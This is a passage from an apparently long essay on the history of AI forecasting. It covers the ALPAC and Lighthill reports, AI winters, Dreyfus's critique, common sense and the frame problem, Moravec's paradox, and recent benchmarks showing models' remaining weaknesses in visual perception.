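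ALPAC argued that machine translation was worse than its competitors, not that forecasts had failed. Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, agrees that the quality was poor and did not seem to justify the money, but he thinks parts of the case were unfair. The committee printed samples from four general systems, two of them still experimental, next to twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. But the 1954 program was built to handle only a small set of sentences. Hutchins also thinks US agencies had spent closer to $12–13 million on machine translation research than the often-quoted $20 million, which included computer equipment and some unrelated linguistics.

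The reaction went well beyond what ALPAC had recommended. Pierce wanted the government to spend $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The Academy printed his recommendation at the front of the report because it feared that the committee's findings alone would end that research too. Large-scale US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, and Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects. ALPAC had said only that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system, but according to Hutchins, the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and interest in it became "almost shameful".

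ALPAC was not solely responsible for the cuts, however. Hutchins points out that projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended by 1964, and that Georgetown University's had received no funding after 1963. Other projects continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

### The Lighthill report

The best-known attack on AI as a whole came from Britain. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluid dynamics and was new to AI. He spent two months reading and talking to people, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey, with comments by four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

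Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the work that was supposed to connect the other two. He called it "building robots", although it included chess programs and any other program that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job. He thought that A and C had achieved respectable but disappointing results and that B had failed. Since B held the field together, he expected AI to split up within 25 years, with A joining engineering and C joining psychology and neurobiology.

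Failed predictions were an explicit part of his case. He wrote that people had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes that were "very far from having been realised". In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He replied that "one may be wise to compare the predictions of the past against performance".

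Most of the survey is about programs, though, and Lighthill repeatedly found that they succeeded only when their programmers had put in a lot of detailed human knowledge about one subject. His favourite example was DENDRAL, which worked out the possible structures of a molecule from measurements of the masses of its fragments. It did well because its makers had studied the chemistry with extreme care. Programs meant to solve any kind of problem had always performed disappointingly on real ones, and he concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

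Several researchers told Lighthill that a recent program by Terry Winograd had restored their optimism. The program, described in Winograd's doctoral thesis at MIT, could converse in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, stack them on command, and query an ambiguous request. Lighthill admired it so much that he added a postscript about it, but it didn't change his mind. A large computer running very sophisticated software could only just manage a slow conversation about blocks, and he thought it couldn't handle a wider range of topics.

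### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed the disappointments above all on a failure to appreciate the combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply with each further step of a search. In chess, for example, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each, so there are 35 × 35 = 1,225 ways to play the next two half-moves (one move by each player). Each further half-move multiplies the total by another 35. The last column of the table assumes a computer that examines a million lines of play per second.

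| Half-moves ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | About 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | About 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | About 2.25 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | About 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

Faster hardware helps little. A computer 35 times as fast can look one half-move further in the same time, and one a million times as fast can look almost four half-moves further. This is why Lighthill thought the explosion would cancel out the benefit of better computers.

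He was even more worried about programs that have to combine pieces of knowledge. Suppose solving a problem means combining the right three facts. With 100 facts there are 161,700 possible trios, and with 1,000 there are about 166 million, so ten times as much knowledge makes the search about a thousand times as long. A shop assistant dealing with a returned pair of shoes knows far more than 1,000 facts about shoes, money, customers and the law, and nobody had a good way to make a program look only at the relevant ones.

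Haigh describes how AI researchers in the 1970s applied the new theory of computational complexity to their work and found that many key problems in planning, learning and reasoning were NP-complete or harder. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem without computing time growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Researchers could still hope for methods that usually worked, but they had much less reason to expect a single method that always would.

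None of this shows that human-level AI is impossible. The combinatorial explosion makes it impractical for a program to try every possibility, but people play chess and run shoe shops without doing that. A chess program can also skip most lines of play without changing its choice of move. In alpha–beta pruning, the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. If it looks at the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only about 3 million of the 2.25 trillion positions eight half-moves ahead.

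Lighthill knew that heuristics could limit the combinatorial explosion, but he thought they proved his point, because people had devised the formula that a chess program used to evaluate positions. He wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human", with the computer adding only speed and reliability. This was a fair description of the chess programs of 1972, but a weaker argument about future programs, because it assumed that people would always have to supply the heuristics. Samuel's checkers program had already learned to evaluate positions better through experience, and in 2017 AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against itself.

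### The replies of McCarthy and Michie

John McCarthy objected in his 1974 *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main scientific work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was an animal or a machine. He also said that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

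The two men disagreed about why general methods were worth having. Lighthill pointed out that conventional engineers had built an automatic landing system safer than human pilots without using AI. McCarthy replied that this system relied on radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. A machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from a road, and avoid cows and potholes would need AI. McCarthy's reply is a good answer to the claim that conventional methods had made AI unnecessary, but it does not show that AI could do the job. He said that the techniques were not nearly ready for the even harder problem of driving a car.

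Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, attacked Lighthill's methods. Lighthill had listed McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans among his influences, but he had only read their papers and had not asked their opinions. Michie also suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the experimental robot when he visited Edinburgh. Michie argued that calling the field "building robots" was like calling aerodynamics "building wind tunnels", because a robot was laboratory equipment for testing theories of intelligence. He listed general results from such work, including alpha–beta pruning.

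The other commentators were split. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, wanted category B to stand for "basic" research and thought the other two categories would suffer without it. But he also thought much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He called the term "artificial intelligence" "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities and said it might be best to forget it soon.

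McCarthy conceded that from time to time someone invents a general scheme for intelligent behaviour, and that faith in two such schemes had led to published predictions of what computers would achieve and when. He wrote that the inventors "were mistaken" and that it would be a great relief to everyone else if they expressed their hopes "in a more guarded form". McCarthy himself had bet £250 on computer chess. He wrote that he would lose the bet if programs could not do better than a good amateur by 1978, and he did lose it.

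McCarthy did not accept that slow progress was a reason to stop. When he debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in 1973, he compared AI to turbulence, which physicists had studied for a century without fully understanding it. He later recalled being "completely floored" when Lighthill, one of the world's experts on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC, which filmed the debate, cut this exchange. McCarthy regretted the cut because the exchange would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

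### Why the money went

The Lighthill report had a large effect in Britain. An introduction to the online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the report as the basis for ending support for AI at all but two universities.

But the council may have been looking for a reason to cut. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered his apparently independent survey from the start. Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) connects the steering with concern about costs. Haigh goes further and says the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research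 was closely tied to practical problems, which made category B an obvious target. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, where the main work was going well while Michie "moved to the sidelines". The predictions had failed, but their failure probably also gave officials a respectable public argument for a decision they had other reasons to want.

In the United States, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from paying for research not directly related to its needs. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while other histories date it to 1969. He attributes it to a fear during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over universities. The law would have hurt basic AI research even if all of Simon's predictions had come true.

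Disappointment played some part in America as well. According to Crevier, DARPA had hoped that a team at Carnegie Mellon would build a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. The team's system recognised speech only if the speaker used words in particular orders. DARPA felt duped, and in 1974 it cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Moravec told Crevier that some DARPA staff had wanted to teach researchers a lesson.

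Haigh doubts that the years from about 1974 to 1980 were an AI winter, though popular histories call them the first one. He found that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, grew from 1,241 in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, to 3,500 by mid-1978, when it included one in eleven of the society's members. Haigh suggests that the cuts fell mostly on the few famous laboratories with big military contracts, whose staff and graduates later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Nils Nilsson, in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept up overall funding.

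These figures show that people did not abandon AI in the 1970s. They are much weaker evidence about whether people gave up on human-level AI, since someone could join SIGART to work on chemistry programs without ever thinking about general intelligence.

### Expert systems and the second boom

The boom of the 1980s was based on expert systems, the sort of program that Lighthill had praised. An expert system contains a specialist's knowledge about one subject, usually as many if–then rules that programmers have collected by interviewing the specialist. The first big commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation work out which parts to include in a customer's computer order. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million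 dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, with a budget of about $850 million. American companies formed a research consortium in response, DARPA began funding AI generously again, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

Muehlhauser concludes that this excitement was mainly about useful narrow programs, not human-level AI. He relies partly on a search for published forecasts by individuals, which found only three between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three estimated when computers would have as much processing power as the brain, and had little to do with expert systems. This evidence supports his conclusion but doesn't prove it, since Muehlhauser warns that the collection consists mostly of forecasts its compilers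 could find easily. The Fifth Generation project is also a partial exception to his view, because its planners wanted machines that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people.

AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" near the top of a boom, as a warning based on what they remembered of the 1970s. At a 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott, who was moderating a panel, spoke of "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and that this would end in disaster. McDermott urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. The name was a play on "nuclear winter", and the panel described a chain reaction in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, funders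 would then make severe cuts, and serious research would end.

The warning came true within a few years, though not quite in the way they had described. Many companies ran their expert systems on computers designed for LISP, the main AI programming language. In 1987 the market for these computers collapsed because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and nearly as good. Expert systems were also expensive to update and made absurd mistakes in unusual cases. A new head of DARPA's computing office dismissed them as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls this the real AI winter and says it lasted two decades.

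Broken promises were only part of the cause here too. Cheaper competing computers would have ruined the makers of LISP machines whatever anyone had predicted, and customers gave up on expert systems largely because the products performed poorly. But the systems had been sold on exaggerated hopes, as Winston and others complained at the time, and the reputation of "AI" suffered along with theirs.

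### New aims and new names

In a 1995 passage quoted by Muehlhauser, Nilsson wrote that AI researchers turned from general problem-solving systems to "expert programs" sometime during the 1970s. One reason he gave was that building general, intelligent systems was "very hard". By 2008, Nilsson could list more than twenty AI techniques for tasks such as searching, learning and reasoning with probabilities, which scientists and companies used in genomics, medicine, geology and aeronautics. He asked whether any of them would help to achieve human-level AI, and left the question open.

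Crevier thought that researchers had deliberately changed how they talked. In the 1970s the older ones gradually realised that their schedule had been "way ahead of reality", and when funding returned, some of them told younger colleagues not to claim too much. They had reason to be careful about their reputations. McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

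Some people stopped using the name "artificial intelligence". When Britain began funding the field again in the early 1980s, officials called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Elsewhere, researchers said they worked on informatics, machine learning or computational intelligence. The journalist John Markoff reported in 2005 that, at the low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". The new names also made it easier to raise money. Some of the new names reflected real differences, since people who worked on machine learning often had different methods and heroes. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, credits the loss of faith in the old approaches with making room for new ideas.

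One group had stopped using the name "artificial intelligence" because it sounded too ambitious. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came from another group, which added "general" because the old name no longer sounded ambitious enough. Many people did neither and just expected human-level AI to take longer. McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had turned out to be harder than the founders thought, but he never concluded that it was impossible.

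### Separating disappointment from lack of money

If a researcher stopped mentioning human-level AI in 1975, readers can't tell from the published papers whether the researcher had stopped believing in it or still believed in it but saw that nobody would fund it.

The funding cuts could not have caused doubts that researchers already had. In Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists, conducted before Lighthill's report came out, 42% of respondents expected to wait more than 50 years for machines with adult human intelligence. Without an earlier survey, nobody can say how many of them had been more hopeful in 1960. Danny Hillis, later a designer of supercomputers, arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. By the time he returned as a graduate student a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult", because methods that worked in simple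 demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. Hillis described technical trouble rather than a shortage of money, though he too was speaking from memory.

Comparing AI with other computing research would help explain the cuts. The Mansfield Amendment applied to everything ARPA funded, including computer graphics and networks. If ARPA cut those fields as deeply as AI, the law is enough to explain the cuts. If it cut AI much more, its disappointment with AI probably explains the difference. AI also lost its funding in Britain, where the amendment did not apply, but the quarrel over Edinburgh makes that case hard to interpret.

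The 1980s provide the best test of why researchers had stopped talking about human-level AI. If the main reason was a lack of money, they should have started again when funding returned. Muehlhauser's three forecasts suggest that they mostly did not, even though the field received billions of dollars. This is fairly good evidence that they had lost confidence, at least in reaching human-level AI soon. It is not decisive, because the new money was for narrow systems, and researchers who wanted some of it still had a reason to keep quiet about human-level AI. An anonymous poll could have revealed what they privately believed, but Muehlhauser knows of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when they expected human-level AI.

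## What researchers had not understood about human thought

The early optimists' predictions would have been much more reasonable if their theory of thinking had been right. They assumed that minds, like computers, are machines that manipulate symbols according to rules, and that researchers could find the mind's rules and write them down. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and his engineer brother, trace this idea to Newell and Simon, who had concluded by 1955 that strings of bits in a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world.

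Newell and Simon later stated this as the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is roughly a digital computer, or anything else that stores symbols and changes them by rules. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes their claim that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If they are right, a big enough computer needs only the right program to be intelligent, and anything intelligent, including the brain, must already work this way. On this view, every good shop assistant has a program for the job in their head, and the researcher only has to extract it.

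### Comparing a program with a person

Newell and Simon asked a person to think aloud while solving a logic puzzle, which was to turn one logical expression into another using a fixed set of twelve rules. They compared the transcript with a record of the steps that their General Problem Solver took on the same puzzle. If the program picked the same rules in the same order as the person, that would be some evidence that it was thinking in the same way.

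Newell and Simon wrote that the program explained everything the person did on the task, with five exceptions. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, thought the exceptions were the most interesting part. At one point the expression had the form "A and B", and a rule allowed the solver to keep either half and drop the other. The person considered both options together, while the program processed them one at a time. Later the person realised that an earlier step should have changed only the left-hand side and went back to correct it, whereas the program applied the rule to the expression it had reached. Newell and Simon admitted that the program contained nothing like this correction and suggested giving it a little hindsight.

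Dreyfus compared this to Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That is unfair, since a first model of one person's reasoning is not a law of physics. His better objection concerned steps that the program took but the person never mentioned. Newell and Simon supposed that the person had taken these steps unconsciously. But they were trying to find out whether people think in such steps, so they were using their theory to fill in the evidence for it.

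Even a perfect match would have left much of human thought unexplained. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people who think aloud put into words what they are attending to in short-term memory. If so, the transcript leaves out anything that happens outside attention, such as how the person saw at a glance that the two halves of the expression were alike. Newell and Simon had also chosen a task that people can describe step by step as they do it, which nobody can do when recognising a face.

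The programmers had also done some of the thinking themselves. For a version of the program that could plan ahead, they sorted the twelve rules into eight "essential" ones, which made large changes, and four "inessential" ones. The program could then sketch a solution with the essential rules before filling in the details. Dreyfus pointed out that choosing the essential rules was the part that took insight, and that people had done it before the program started.

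### Dreyfus's critique

In his critique for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded early and then run into unexpected trouble. Machines that read print are a typical case. In 1957 a researcher promised that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, reported a more careful estimate of five years. By 1963 an expert saw no prospect of a versatile print reader.

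Most researchers concluded from such difficulties that their programs needed better heuristics. Dreyfus thought that people had no better heuristics and instead avoided the difficulties altogether by using abilities that the programs lacked.

He called one of these fringe consciousness, the use of information that a person is not attending to. In his example, a person betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. People don't run through a list of such possibilities, yet they notice when one matters. A program would never finish checking every fact that might be relevant, but if it skipped some, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

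People can also tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental, as the programmers did when they sorted the logic rules. They also tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand one mile away" to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Neither listener needs an exact distance, because the situation makes the phrase precise enough. Dreyfus thought that a computer would get stuck in a loop, because it would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could use any of them, and each word's meaning depends on the others.

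He concluded that programs would keep improving at simple formal tasks, such as proving theorems in elementary logic, but would make little progress on everyday activities, such as using language. He expected those activities to require an entirely different kind of computer, and he recommended that people and computers work together in the meantime. His title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

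Dreyfus did not claim to have proved that machines can never be intelligent. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations that describe it. But he thought this was hopeless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take far too long.

### The first-step fallacy

The optimists defended their programs as small steps in the right direction. Feigenbaum and his colleague Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Bar-Hillel gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the mistake of treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the goal, when there may be no such path. By 1982 the phrase had appeared in *Fortune* magazine,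 in an article that Muehlhauser quotes.

The optimists wrongly assumed that the problems they had solved were representative of those that remained. Researchers solve the easy problems first. Bar-Hillel wrote that the early problems in machine translation had been "many but just the simplest ones", and that the few left over were very hard. A program that has solved 90% of the problems on a list may therefore have done much less than 90% of the work.

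But calling this a fallacy shows only that early success does not prove there is a path to human-level AI, which is not evidence against one. Some early successes do lead to further progress, but to recognise them in advance, a researcher would need to know what problems remained. In 1965 neither side knew enough about human thought to say what those problems were.

### A hostile reception

Dreyfus's colleagues at MIT were furious. Papert (1968) called Dreyfus's discussion irresponsible in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo from the university's AI project, and wrote that "his facts are almost always wrong". Papert said that his maiden Aunt Agatha held the same conclusions just as firmly, and he enjoyed pointing out that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while the paper was in press.

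Papert's memo is partly abuse, but several of its objections are good. Papert complained that Dreyfus took difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs. Dreyfus also wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, although programmers had much faster methods. And Dreyfus relied too much on how thinking feels. Papert noted that a clear blue sky looks perfectly smooth, although the retina that detects it is a mosaic of separate cells. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks people can't be taking unconscious steps because they don't notice any, but it also counts against trusting what people say about their thinking when they think aloud.

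Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology" without asking whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better.

Reading the 1965 text half a century later, Muehlhauser found its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", though he had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics. He noticed that AI researchers had hardly responded to Dreyfus, and had often misrepresented him when they did. He also found that Dreyfus was sloppy with words, often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time.

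That distinction probably settles most of the disagreement between Dreyfus and Papert. Large neural networks now cope with ambiguous language on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong to expect that this would need a different kind of machine. Papert was right that capacity mattered enormously. But nobody got these results by finding the rules of human thought and writing them down, the method Dreyfus was attacking.

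### Common sense and Cyc

Bar-Hillel illustrated what the programs lacked with a story in which Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The story says, "The box was in the pen." An English speaker knows at once that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Neither the grammar nor the other words in the sentence show this. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes at length, Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to get this right. He called the idea of giving the computer a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", since the facts people know are in a sense infinite.

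In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), a project to record the things that real encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. It began at the research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Lenat's staff typed in this knowledge as statements of formal logic. He hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading.

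To interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence, Cyc would need to be told that a thing inside a container is smaller than the container, that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, and that playpens are bigger than toy boxes. Each statement then needs exceptions. A tent can be folded to fit inside a bag much smaller than the tent itself, so Cyc would also need to be told about folding, and that boxes of toys don't fold. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023, by which time it contained tens of millions of statements. Cyc had some commercial and government uses, but it never acquired general common sense by reading.

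Language models now interpret the sentence about the pen correctly, though nobody programmed them with the size of a playpen. They learned that knowledge, or something that works like it, from text. So Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could do this. But he also wrote that he did not believe machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn, and he was right about that decades before these models existed.

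### The frame problem

Common sense includes knowing what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot in a shoe shop moves a box from the counter to a shelf. Its programmers have given it a rule that after it puts a box on a shelf, the box is on the shelf. If the shop door was open before the move, a small child would say it is still open, but this does not follow from the rule. The programmers have to add that moving a box leaves the door as it was, and do the same for the till, the lights and the colour of the box.

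John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. The number of extra rules grows quickly. With 50 kinds of action and 200 facts that an action might change, there are 50 × 200 = 10,000 combinations to consider, and in nearly all of them the action doesn't change the fact.

The obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays the same unless the program has information to the contrary. The planning program for the robot Shakey used roughly this rule. Each action had a list of the facts that it changed, and the program left all the others alone. This works as long as the programmers can list every effect. But moving the shoebox also moves the receipt inside it, and the box may then block the assistant's view of the door.

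The general rule that things stay the same also turned out to be surprisingly hard to state in logic. In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed this with a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a man. The sensible conclusion is that the man dies, but the leading logical methods also allowed the conclusion that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. Each conclusion contains only one exception to the rule, so the rule gave no reason to prefer the sensible one.

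Logicians found good solutions to this narrow problem by the early 1990s. They did not solve the wider problem of how to tell which parts of a large body of knowledge an event affects. That is much the same as the problem of the horse and the goldenrod.

### Moravec's paradox

Researchers had also misjudged which abilities were difficult. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

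A robot looking for the left shoe of a pair in a heap gets only a grid of numbers for brightness and colour from its camera. A brown shoe in shadow may produce the same numbers as a black one in bright light, and another shoe may cover half of the target. The robot has to work out which numbers belong to the same object, what the hidden part looks like, and where to grip the shoe. A toddler does all this without effort, but nobody can explain how.

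Moravec attributed the ease of seeing and moving to evolution. He estimated that the brain's machinery for these skills contains the results of about a billion years of experience, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin layer on top. People find seeing easy because they are extremely good at it. Minsky, quoted by Mitchell, made a similar point: "we're least aware of what our minds do best." This would explain the founders' mistake. They judged a task's difficulty by the effort it took them, so they worked on chess and logic and overlooked skills whose rules nobody could state.

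### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote her paper in 2021, when the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020 had not arrived. She blames AI's cycles of optimism and disappointment partly on a limited understanding of intelligence, and describes four fallacies that make even experts overconfident. The old forecasts she quotes include one from 1961 by Claude Shannon, who has a reputation as a sceptic. He confidently expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years.

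The first fallacy she describes, that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, is the same as the first-step fallacy. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM said much the same of its quiz-playing program Watson, and someone called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. Deep Blue and Watson are good examples of the fallacy, since nobody built today's general systems by extending either of them. But GPT-3 is a poor example, because its successors came largely from scaling up the same approach, and one of them, GPT-4.5, passed for human in Turing's game.

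Mitchell could reasonably reply that GPT-3 was never narrow in the way Deep Blue was, because it could already translate, summarise and answer questions without reprogramming. But this reply makes the fallacy less useful as a warning, because a forecaster has to know beforehand which systems are narrow.

Moravec's paradox shows that it is a mistake to assume that what is easy for people is easy for AI, and that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Mitchell finds this mistake in Simon's claim that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". She also finds it in a 2016 claim by Andrew Ng, a leader in machine learning, that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second.

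Recent evidence from vision strongly supports her. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of task. Claude Fable 5, which does very well at reasoning and programming, solved three. Only three people took the test, but they averaged 96.1% and none scored below 94%, so testing more people would hardly have closed the gap. Many of these problems probably take people more than a second, so the results don't strictly refute Ng. Models released since July 2026 may also do better.

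Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded pavement, but machines became good at it within a few years. Perhaps conversation was easier for them than the other two because people have written down enormous amounts of language for a program to learn from, while hardly anyone has recorded how they see or keep their balance. If so, how hard a task is for machines depends less on how easily people do it than on how much of it they have recorded.

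The third mistake on Mitchell's list is giving programs and tests misleading names. McDermott complained in 1976 that researchers fooled themselves about what their programs did by giving parts of them names such as "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics. He suggested that a researcher call such a part "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of tests. Programs outscored people on tests whose names mentioned reading comprehension or language understanding, and headlines then announced that computers read better than humans. But a program could often score well by learning statistical shortcuts.

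Rewording the questions can reveal such shortcuts. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models this way. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the median model solved 93.8% in the original wording. But it failed 18% of these in at least one other wording, and the worst model failed 82% of those it had originally solved. The median model also solved 64% of the problems it had originally failed when they were worded in some other way.

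The original score was therefore fair as an average. The result in the original wording differed from the result in most wordings on only 3.4% of the maths problems, but on 15.3% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The description "can do school maths" is more questionable, because someone who can do school maths should not get a problem wrong just because a sentence has changed, although people do occasionally misread one. McDermott's advice still seems sound for most models, but less urgent for the best.

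The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell objects that nearly all AI research has treated intelligence as separable from a body. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises her view more cautiously. She thinks that nothing mysterious beyond the brain is responsible for intelligence, but that it is hard to understand without considering the body and surroundings the brain works in. Dreyfus had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 1965, but chose not to defend it there.

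The argument that human thought depends on having a body has aged worst, at least as a forecast. Language models have no bodies, yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among AI's recent achievements a gold-medal performance in the world finals of university programming and computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A great deal of intellectual work evidently doesn't require a body. The models may draw on the bodily experience of the people who wrote their training text, but that would mean a machine can get the benefit of a body second-hand. The failures in vision are also weak evidence for the argument, because the problems are pictures on a screen that a person could solve sitting still.

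### What remains of the gap

*Humanity's First Exam* is the best recent measure of how much trouble AI models still have with tasks that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected social media posts in which people showed off silly mistakes by new models, then wrote fresh questions of the same sort. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

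The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from about 80% to 92%. Weaker models' scores fell much further. The share of groups that one of them could solve at least sometimes was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved reliably.

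The best models' drop from 97% to 86% mostly reflects how small error rates add up. Consistent success on a group requires at least four correct answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Small error rates still matter a lot in practice. A shop assistant who made 100 easy judgements a day with 97% accuracy would get about three wrong.

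The test also exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for remaining failures. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure would look absurd. They counted a task as easy if most people could do it, and people make careless mistakes too.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Only four of the 136 groups test common sense about the physical world, which Lenat worked on for half his life. This may be because it had become hard to find questions of this kind that models would get wrong, though Kelly and colleagues may simply have written fewer of them.

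The weakness in vision is unlikely to result from how they chose their questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) took the opposite approach, selecting 2,876 visual questions because people find them easy, regardless of how models do, and still found consistent weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. That fits Moravec's view that seeing is separate from reasoning and much older.

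## Must a mind be understood before it can be built?

Nobody in 1970 could explain how a child recognises a shoe or follows a story, and many people took that as a reason to doubt human-level AI. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the earliest researchers were already asking how they could get a machine "to think like a human" without knowing how humans think. Written out in steps, the argument is:

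1. Building human-level AI requires a theory of human thought.
2. No such theory exists or is close.
3. So human-level AI is not close.

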